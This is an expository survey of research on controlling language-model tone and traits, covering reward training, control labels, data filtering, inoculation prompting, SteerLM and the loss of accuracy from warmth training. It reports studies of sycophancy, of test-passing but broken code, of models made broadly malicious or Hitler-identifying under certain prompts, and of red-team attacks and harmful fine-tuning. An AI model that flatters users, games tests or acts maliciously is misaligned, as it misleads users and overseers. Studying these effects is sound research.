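Researchers have since built versions of Niu and Bansal's remedy, in which the reward depends on the request. The version closest to tone rewrites text at a chosen intensity. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite Yelp reviews at sentiment levels from one to five stars, and kept the rewrites that a classifier judged to be at the right level. They trained a smaller model to produce these rewrites when given the requested level, which is ordinary conditional training. They then used PPO to reward the model for matching the requested level while preserving the meaning. They did the same for news summaries at four reading levels.

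| Task | GPT-4o-mini with an instruction | Conditional training | With the best reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: average miss, in stars | 0.306 | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| Reading ease: average miss, in points | 15.44 | 8.81 | 5.55 |

The reward made almost no difference to sentiment, but it cut the error in reading ease by more than a third. The largest improvement was at college level, where the error fell from 12.27 points to 5.71. Reading ease is calculated from the length of sentences and words, so the model can learn to hit it precisely. Conditional training had already come close to the requested sentiment, which left less room to improve. Most tones are more like sentiment than reading ease, because a classifier has to judge them. The extra accuracy in reading ease came at the expense of shared wording between the rewrites and the originals.

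Requests can also combine several qualities, so the reward has to account for the mix. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the wanted score for each quality in front of the message. Their reward adds up the quality scores, weighted according to the request, and subtracts a penalty if the replies' average scores miss the wanted ones by more than a set amount. They tested this on a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. With only the weighted sum as the reward, one activity dominated, whatever mix the weights were meant to produce, because spending all the time on the activity that scores more gives the highest total. A chatbot rewarded for 60% humour and 40% seriousness could likewise joke all the time. Adding the penalty made the fisherman's results follow the request.

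Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, kept the weighted sum but changed which requests the model is trained on. Their method, MAESTRO, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each message and uses PPO to train one model on many such mixes, gradually shifting towards those the model currently handles worst. Adapting the schedule matters because no fixed one suited every pair of qualities. Training mostly on balanced mixes worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with only a narrow range.

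Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with Rewards-in-Context, a form of conditional training that writes target scores into the prompt and trains with the next-token loss, partly on the model's own replies. Both methods used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

| Measure | Rewards-in-Context | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Range of humour and helpfulness combinations reached | 4.55 | 8.87 |
| Reward for the worst-served mix of humour and helpfulness | −0.05 | 1.08 |
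| Training time for harmlessness and helpfulness | 20.12 GPU hours | 8.95 GPU hours |

The first row is the hypervolume, the area of score combinations that the model's replies match or beat. MAESTRO also took less than a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each of eleven mixes. When the researchers scored the same replies with reward models not used in training, Rewards-in-Context lost most of its performance, while MAESTRO stayed ahead. This result weakens the case for labels more than any other. It may be surprising, because reward optimisation gives a model a stronger incentive to exploit a scorer's quirks, but a model can evidently learn those quirks from conditional training on the scorer's numbers too.

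These figures all come from reward models, not people, and the humour scorer favoured brief, casual replies, so the humour scores may partly reflect brevity. Asking for only one quality can also produce an unhelpful reply. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, MAESTRO listed deer and ducks at 100% helpful, advised checking the local laws at an even mix, and refused to answer at 100% harmless. Rewards-in-Context did better on two measures in a summarisation task. Its rewards were the most even across mixes, and its lowest reward for any mix was slightly higher than MAESTRO's (−0.24 against −0.28). But a model can achieve even rewards by ignoring the requested mix, and the task involved little trade-off between qualities.

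Some qualities don't need a separate setting. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, checked how often human raters' scores for helpfulness and for a second quality favoured different replies. When the second quality was correctness, this happened in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities at every weighting. With conciseness, it happened in 77.4% of pairs, and the models had to trade one quality for the other. A developer could run the same check on warmth and accuracy before deciding whether warmth needs its own label. But the check failed on scores from GPT-4, partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive replies that distorted their scores.

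Tsoi and Dönmez also tested ways to handle a new request without training another model, such as using the model trained for the most similar request or merging the two nearest models. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained for the exact request. That supports training one model on many requests, as MAESTRO does, over training separate models and then reusing or merging them for new requests.

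Conditional training still has some advantages. It doesn't need a scorer that can judge new text, so it can use a volunteer's rating or a web address as a label. It can also run on a whole pretraining collection, whereas generating and scoring new replies on that scale would take a great deal of computation. Reward training needs a model that already produces each tone occasionally, and training on labelled text can provide one. In Gu and colleagues' system, the labelled stage achieved nearly all of the control over sentiment before the reward was added. If a developer has a reliable scorer for each tone and mainly wants a fine-tuned chatbot to match requested levels more exactly, the 2026 results support adding a reward to the labels.

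## Tone labels compared with filtering the data

Rewards and labels can both use every passage in a collection, whereas filtering discards some of them. One argument for filtering is that a labelled model can still be rude at any time, but supporters of labels can answer that a model needs rude text to recognise rudeness and to write it on request. If the developer keeps that text, it also affects the model's default tone, so ordinary requests need a polite label.

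### A direct comparison on small models

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues made the most direct comparison of labelling and filtering. They trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. For toxicity, they used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They scored the toxicity of every sentence with Detoxify and, for the labelled model, put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, except for a random 1% left unlabelled. Labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

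They compared this with ordinary training and four other methods:

- Filtering removed low-scoring documents but kept the number of training tokens the same.
- Unlikelihood training made good sentences more probable and the tokens of bad ones less probable.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplied each sentence's contribution to training by e^(reward/β), so better sentences counted for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression did the same with the difference between the reward and the model's own estimate of it.

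Each model then wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The labelled model started from the good token, and the software blocked it from writing either label. Detoxify gave the ordinary model's texts an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the labelled model's 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering gave the second-lowest average, after the labelled model. Both scores were still falling when training ended, so training on more text would probably have lowered them further.

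The researchers repeated the experiment with two other goals: avoiding personal information and following PEP 8, a style guide for Python. Labels did best on personal information, but filtering did best on code style. The code style result weakens the case for labels because code style, like tone, concerns how something is written rather than what it says.

The evidence on ability is also less one-sided than the argument against filtering suggests. Korbak and colleagues' main measure was how far a model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. By that measure, filtering cost more ability than any other method on personal information and code, and labels gave the best trade-off on toxicity. The labelled models also slightly beat ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage, while filtering lowered accuracy. But filtering was the only method that matched ordinary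 training on a programming test that allowed 100 attempts per problem. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and got these average scores:

| Training method | Models trained to avoid toxicity | Models trained to avoid personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Labels | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
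| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Filtering clearly didn't severely harm these models. The 0.4-point gap between labels and filtering on toxicity could be noise, because repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about half a point.

To test the models under attack, the researchers had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write openings that were likely to lead to offensive text. Over ten rounds, they showed it the most successful openings so far and had it write more like them. The best opening led to text with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one. Filtering and labels both resisted the attacks well across the three tasks. Unlikelihood training resisted them best on toxicity and worst on personal information. Every model was still getting worse after the tenth round, so deleting the toxic text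 hadn't made a model incapable of producing it.

The experiment leaves half of the dispute untested because Korbak and colleagues always asked for good text. They didn't measure whether the bad token produced convincing rudeness or whether the labelled model was better at recognising rudeness. Detoxify also supplied the labels and scored the results, so reproducing its errors, including any bias against a dialect, would count as success.

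### Labelling from the start of training

Most developers train on unlabelled text first and deal with tone later. Korbak and colleagues tested this order by switching to labels after 50% or 90% of the training. Both models were more toxic than the one trained with labels throughout. The model with labels throughout also produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model with labels for the second half of training and 0.0023 for the model with labels for the last tenth. Ten rounds of attack on the fully labelled model did about as much damage as one round on a model that got its labels late.

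The comparison is somewhat unfair to late labels. Adding new tokens to a trained model made it temporarily worse for about 100 million tokens of training, and the shorter fine-tuning run lasted only about 330 million. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results weren't competitive with the other methods. The experiment supports early labels over late ones, but it doesn't show how early labels compare with well-run reward optimisation.

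The models were also tiny by current standards. Korbak and colleagues mention a larger follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, which got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested a related method on models of 1.7 billion parameters. Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness and inserted a warning tag at random points in the unsafe passages. The tags made up 5% of the passages' length, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

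The model learns to predict this tag, whereas it is given a tone label in front of the request. As the model writes, the software keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. What the model learned from harmful text thus helps to detect harm, which would be impossible if that text had been filtered out.

Maini and colleagues built up their training text in stages. After each stage, they gave the model ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless maths problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The maths step matters because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training.

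| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| With lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Full system, including the tag | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safest text was also a smaller and less varied collection, which could explain some of the difference.

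A model given the tag only in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, against about 8% for a model whose pretraining text included it. But the first model had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% is a better guide to what the tag adds. These figures measure compliance, and a model can comply politely or refuse rudely, so they apply to tone only by analogy.

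Rewriting is another option for the technical forum with rude experts. A language model could make each bad-tempered post polite and keep the printer fix. The assistant would then learn the fix but not the rudeness, so it would be no better than a filtered model at writing a rude character. Rewriting can also change more than it appears to. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm rewrites made models less accurate.

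### What a model loses without rude text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested the effects of filtering on models of 1.5 billion parameters. They used Perspective to score C4, a large collection of web pages, removed documents above various toxicity thresholds, and trained a model on what remained. Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxic text, even after every model had been fine-tuned on toxic and harmless examples. On every test, the model that best identified toxic text was the one trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed.

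Filtering also affected the models' performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. The researchers tested the models on about 30 sets of questions on subjects such as biomedicine and common sense.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
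| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Some of the loss may come from having less text. But removing the least toxic 8% raised the score, so the kind of text matters as well as the amount. One reason may be that toxic documents scored higher, on average, on the researchers' measure of quality. Books were among the most profane text in the Pile and also among the highest in quality. When the researchers left books out, the model was 1.3% worse at identifying toxicity and 6.2% less prone to writing toxic text.

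These drawbacks are small. Removing only the worst 2% of documents doesn't measurably worsen the model's answers to general questions, and a developer who needs a good detector of hostile emails can train a separate model.

A more surprising argument for keeping toxic text is that it can make the finished model less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. As the share of 4chan text rose, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the models' internal activity. That should help activation steering, which needs a direction in that activity that corresponds to little besides toxicity.

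The researchers gave the models two sets of prompts and scored the continuations for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Training text | Control method | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
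| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Labelled with toxicity scores | Label for zero toxicity | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Labelled in words | Label for non-toxic text | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

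Without any control, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same model was less toxic than the clean one, with almost no increase in loss. But the advantage depended on the test. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on the Toxigen prompts, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, while the two were about equal on RealToxicityPrompts. Increasing the share of 4chan text beyond 10% made the steered models more toxic again.

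The benefit extended beyond steering to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. After this training, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the model with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 13.0.

In this table, labels do barely better on RealToxicityPrompts than the clean model with no control. But Li and colleagues appear to have added the labels to the clean text, which contained little toxicity to label. A fairer test would label the 4chan text too. Their results suggest this test is worth running, because if a model represents toxicity more clearly after reading more of it, it should also learn a toxicity label more easily.

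### The strongest case for filtering

Labelling leaves a model able to write in unwanted tones, which matters most with open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them. On a hosted service, a developer can stop users from entering the rude label, for instance by giving labels a separate input channel, but this isn't possible when the model runs on someone else's computer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed how well filtering can work in this situation. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% of those in a final, more specialised stage. In another, they used a classifier in the final stage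 to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did no worse on general tests. They scored at about chance on the harder of two tests of the dangerous topics, in which the model judged each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this attack, whereas a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

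O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering would do the same for rudeness. If it did, it would be the obvious choice for a developer who never wants a rude reply. They tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text, and these didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing a series of bad examples could also get around the filtering. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

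Two other details of their study suggest that filtering would work less well for tone than for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could answer dangerous questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer. With tone, almost any prompt can supply the missing example, because an insulting message itself shows how to insult. The researchers also expect attackers to struggle to find good training text, since the biological data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, but an attacker who wanted rude text could get it free from any large forum.

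Filtering for tone would also be harder. A text about modifying a virus usually contains technical terms, but contempt can consist entirely of ordinary words, so a filter strict enough to remove it would remove much else. The *Deep Ignorance* result, though good evidence for deleting recipes for weapons, is therefore only weak evidence for deleting bad-tempered text. A developer could reasonably filter out the dangerous knowledge and label the tone. Researchers have also begun to try marking knowledge instead of deleting it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a proposal by Lee, Han and Yun to mark dual-use knowledge with tokens.

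### Naming a trait to keep it out

Labels can also keep a trait out of a model's default behaviour when every training example shows that trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training text, then left the instruction out when they used the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same technique in parallel for problems such as sycophancy and code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

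In their clearest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on short maths questions with the answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

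In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the instruction came before only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. It reliably answered in Spanish when a matching instruction came before the French half instead.

Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. In next-token training, the push to raise the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so the model still learns those. This explanation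 fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that an instruction works better the more strongly it produces the trait before training.

Unlike conditional training with a new control token, the method therefore depends on what the model already understands. In Tan and colleagues' tests, putting a meaningless string in front of every example had no protective effect. They could make a phrase work by first teaching the model its meaning, but not reliably. After they trained a small model to speak Spanish as "Bob" and to use capitals as "Alice", "You are Bob" worked about as well as the instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked much less well than the instruction to use capitals.

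In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give a new control token that kind of meaning. Their model had 120 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Korbak and colleagues'. They trained it on 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly in a "quarantine" setting, which the token named, and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous financial, medical or sporting advice, with the token in the instructions. In some versions, the advice was also in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean English. Finally, they tested the model without the token.

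| Measure | Same instructions, no invented documents | With invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky advice | 49% | 21% |
| Other bad behaviour | 41% | 17% |

The styles mostly carried over to replies without the token, as the researchers wanted. The invented documents had tied the token to bad behaviour, and only that behaviour was confined to replies with the token. A tone label therefore has to be about the tone. If a developer marks rude posts as "unsafe" and the model takes this to refer to the advice in them, the rudeness may spread to its ordinary replies.

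The method also didn't work reliably on related models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and a plain instruction asking for harmful advice did at least as well overall. So there is evidence that a control token can contain a trait at this scale, but there is no dependable way to do it yet.

### How inoculated traits leak

An inoculated trait remains in the model, and other prompts can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which fine-tuning had taught models to identify as Hitler. The researchers inoculated them with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the models identified as Hitler without the instruction, but they did so 90% of the time when it was present, and slight rewordings of it also brought the trait back at high rates. Malicious or otherwise misaligned answers fell from 11%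 to 2% with no instruction but rose to 13% under some other prompts.

Even instructions to behave well can trigger bad behavior. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model that had learned to write insecure code, and found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still make it behave maliciously in general. In *Conditional misalignment*, an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character had a similar effect on models inoculated with a different prompt. The models may respond more to the subject of an instruction than to the request itself. If tone labels worked the same way, "don't be sarcastic" could produce sarcasm.

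Inoculation can also affect traits it doesn't mention. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capital letters less well, and Tan and colleagues couldn't explain why. This didn't happen in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

A developer who wants every tone wants each trait to return under its own label. The problem arises when a similar phrase has the same effect as the label. A dedicated token should help, because users don't type it by accident and the software can stop the model from writing it, as Korbak and colleagues did. But it doesn't solve the problem, because in O'Brien, Young and colleagues' experiment, instructions that resembled those used in fine-tuning increased bad behaviour even without the token.

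*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines a fix that puts the inoculating instruction back in front of the model's own well-behaved replies and trains the model on the result. This aims to make the instruction harmless, which suits a trait that nobody should be able to call up. For a tone that some users want, the developer would have to train on rewordings and near misses of the label and leave out the label itself.

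## Setting several labels at once, and what tone does to accuracy

Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding toast may want it funny, short and free of insults. A developer can give each of these qualities its own label, but a model has trouble separating qualities that usually occur together in its training text. Warmth and agreement may be one such pair, so a warm label could make answers less accurate.

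### How SteerLM works

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a chatbot of 43 billion parameters at Nvidia to take seven scores with every request. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict scores. It reads messages and replies from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers had rated the replies, and learns to write the ratings as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". The seven qualities are quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness, each on a scale from 0 to 9.
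2. Use this model to score all the training conversations. The researchers had 48,800 from OpenAssistant and 348,600 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection without such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a language model on replies preceded by their scores, with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for replies of the highest quality, with the other scores set to combinations found in the training data. Score these replies and fine-tune on them too. Each reply carries the scores it earned, which may differ from the ones requested.

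The researchers added the parts one at a time and had GPT-4 compare the resulting chatbots with ChatGPT 3.5 on 80 questions. Each row below adds one part to the row above.

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant replies without labels | 79.7% |
| Volunteers' ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| Extra training on 3,400 top-rated replies | 98.1% |
| Predicted scores in place of volunteers' ratings | 102.7% |
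| HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the chatbot's identity | 103.7% |
| The model's own scored replies | 104.2% |

The labels made the largest difference. Predicted scores worked better than the volunteers' own ratings, probably because some volunteers were stricter than others and the predictor applied one standard to everything. The fourth step added only half a point.

The humour label could change a reply a lot. When the researchers asked "What's a good way to spend a day?" with humour set between 0 and 3, the model gave a long list of activities. At 6, it added a reminder to brush your teeth and "go to bed at a reasonable hour". At 9, it wrote "By spending it with you, of course!", which is playful but not very useful as a suggestion.

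The label could also change the model's statements about itself. When asked for a joke, the model gave one at a humour setting of 9 but replied "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or below. Dong and colleagues think this could suit a formal chatbot, but such a chatbot could also decline to joke without claiming that it doesn't know any.

Toxicity was harder to control. The researchers tested the model on the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. The model's replies had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.063 with the label at 0 and 0.104 with the label at 9. The higher label made the replies more toxic, but they stayed mild on average, probably in part because OpenAssistant's mostly polite replies gave the model few toxic examples.

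### Comparisons with reward-trained models

People also preferred SteerLM to ChatGPT 3.5, but by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did. Dong and colleagues estimated from twelve volunteers' rankings that SteerLM would win 59% of the time, compared with 66% from GPT-4's judgements. The confidence intervals for the two chatbots' human ratings overlapped. SteerLM's replies were also longer, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to rate long replies higher.

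These comparisons set the quality and helpfulness labels to their highest scores and all other labels, including humour, to 0. They therefore tested whether labels could produce good replies, not whether they could produce different tones.

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison using versions of one model, Llama 2 70B. They first collected 37,120 replies, which about 200 people in the United States rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained the score predictor on these ratings and OpenAssistant's, then used it to label the OpenAssistant conversations for fine-tuning. They left out the fourth step this time because it had brought little improvement.

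MT Bench, in the table below, has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions to measure how much probability the model gives to the true answers.

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant without labels | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
| Direct preference optimisation on OpenAssistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
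| Reward optimisation on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own reward-trained version | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 |
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |

People ranked SteerLM above Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons and above the model rewarded on HH-RLHF in 62.9%. The HH-RLHF model also took five times as much computation to train as SteerLM. But only SteerLM had the new HelpSteer ratings, so its advantage could come from better ratings as much as from using labels.

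### When one label brings another

The HelpSteer ratings also show which qualities tend to occur together. A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. The right-hand column comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later collection with replies from stronger models and at least three raters for each reply.

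| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

If helpful replies tend to be long, a model trained with only a helpfulness label will learn to write at length when asked to be helpful. In a linear fit to the HelpSteer ratings, the most helpful replies score about one point higher for verbosity, on the five-point scale, than the least helpful. In HelpSteer2, the difference is only about 0.14 points.

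A separate verbosity label lets the developer ask for a reply that is both helpful and short. Raising that label in the HelpSteer model increased the average reply length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The complexity label had much less effect, raising the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Labels for different qualities can still affect one another. Wang and colleagues retrained the HelpSteer model several times, leaving out one label each time. The TruthfulQA score rose from 0.561 to 0.575 without the helpfulness label, which they take as a sign that training for helpfulness alone can make a model less correct. Leaving out correctness lowered the score to 0.547, as expected, but leaving out verbosity lowered it more, to 0.522. Either the verbosity label carried information about truthfulness, or chance differences between training runs can be this large.

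Setting several labels also makes it easy to ask for a combination the model has hardly seen. SteerLM's seven scores with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, far more than its roughly 400,000 training conversations could cover. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so hardly any replies can be very helpful and also badly wrong. A novelist who wants a useful-sounding but false answer from a fictional quack is therefore asking for a rare combination. SteerLM's fourth step used only combinations that already occurred in the data, so it gave the model no practice with new ones.

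Safety and helpfulness can conflict more seriously. *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (Tuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes making both controllable, because a model that puts safety first helps users less and one that puts helpfulness first may cause harm. Suppose a dataset has 500 safe replies about mixing cleaning products, and 450 of them are refusals. A model that has learned the "safe" label exactly will refuse 90% of the time. Adding a "helpful" label should select the other 50 replies, which explain what not to mix, but a model may learn poorly from so few.

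In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use control tokens for individual safety rules, and a developer can combine these tokens to suit the user, region or application. They argue that building one fixed policy into a model's parameters entangles safety with the model's general abilities.

### What became of SteerLM

The original SteerLM had no explicit way to make replies match the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, calculates what the model should write from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier derivation for a single label. The labelled model writes ten replies to each message, and each reply gets a weight:

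weight = p(reply | message) × p(scores | message, reply) / p(reply | message, scores)

The first factor comes from a model without labels, the second from the score predictor, and the divisor from the original labelled model. The software rescales the weights to add up to 1 and compares them with the replies' current shares. Suppose two replies are equally likely under both language models, but the predictor gives one a 60% chance of having the requested scores and the other a 20% chance. Their rescaled weights are 75% and 25%, while their current shares are 50% each, so training makes the first reply more probable and the second less probable.

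The researchers compared several methods on Llama 3 70B. Arena Hard, in the last column, consists mostly of difficult programming questions.

| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 0.603 | 39.6 |
| Repeated direct preference optimisation | 8.09 | 0.633 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 39.1 |

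SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT Bench, where many requests have several requirements, but direct preference optimisation did better on the other two tests. PPO's TruthfulQA score dropped the most, which the researchers suspect is because its training messages included few multiple-choice questions. They focused on one set of scores, intended to produce good replies in general, so the results don't show whether SteerLM 2.0 follows unusual requests better. They found that verbosity and complexity settings of 2 worked better than the earlier settings of 4, because the replies in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long.

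*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports poor results from its own version of SteerLM, which moved far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from the original in several ways, so Nvidia's models may not have the same problem.

The ratings became more influential than the labels. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) then moved from ratings of separate qualities to people's preferences across a range of tasks and languages. *Poolwise* (2026) uses the older ratings to evaluate reward models, and *ORBIT* (2026) uses three of the HelpSteer qualities to test activation steering that tries to make replies more helpful, more coherent and less verbose at once.

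Another limitation is that a developer with a hand-picked list of labels must repeat the training to add a quality. Castillo and colleagues address this with 844 labels derived from patterns in another model's internal activity. A user can describe the wanted behaviour in one sentence, and software translates it into a mix of labels. Simply matching the sentence to the labels' descriptions worked badly, producing mixes with a similarity of 0.03 to those fitted from examples. A learned correction raised this to 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match.

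### What warmth training did to accuracy

HelpSteer's labels describe how useful, long or complicated a reply is. The main evidence on warmth comes from an experiment whose journal version appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The experiment used five models, which were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

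GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in the training conversations. Its instructions, which Ibrahim and colleagues printed in their earlier version, were to preserve every fact, leave code and equations alone, and add little length, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. The researchers checked 50 rewrites by hand. Reassurance may have added claims to some of the rewrites, as in the warm reply about the rent.

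All five models made more errors after the training. Before it, their error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

| Task | Average rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, reworded as a relative's questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The rise of 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract is well above the overall average of 7.43 and presumably comes from the worse combinations of model and question.

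The researchers then added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
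| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any personal remark, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap was 6.8 points on plain questions. False beliefs also increased the original models' errors, but by a smaller amount.

One reply shows how a warm tone can introduce invented content. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for "the mix-up earlier" and told the user "You're absolutely right", though there had been no mix-up and the user had only asked a question. The model then named John Swinney, but it was Alex Salmond who resigned, and Swinney succeeded him.

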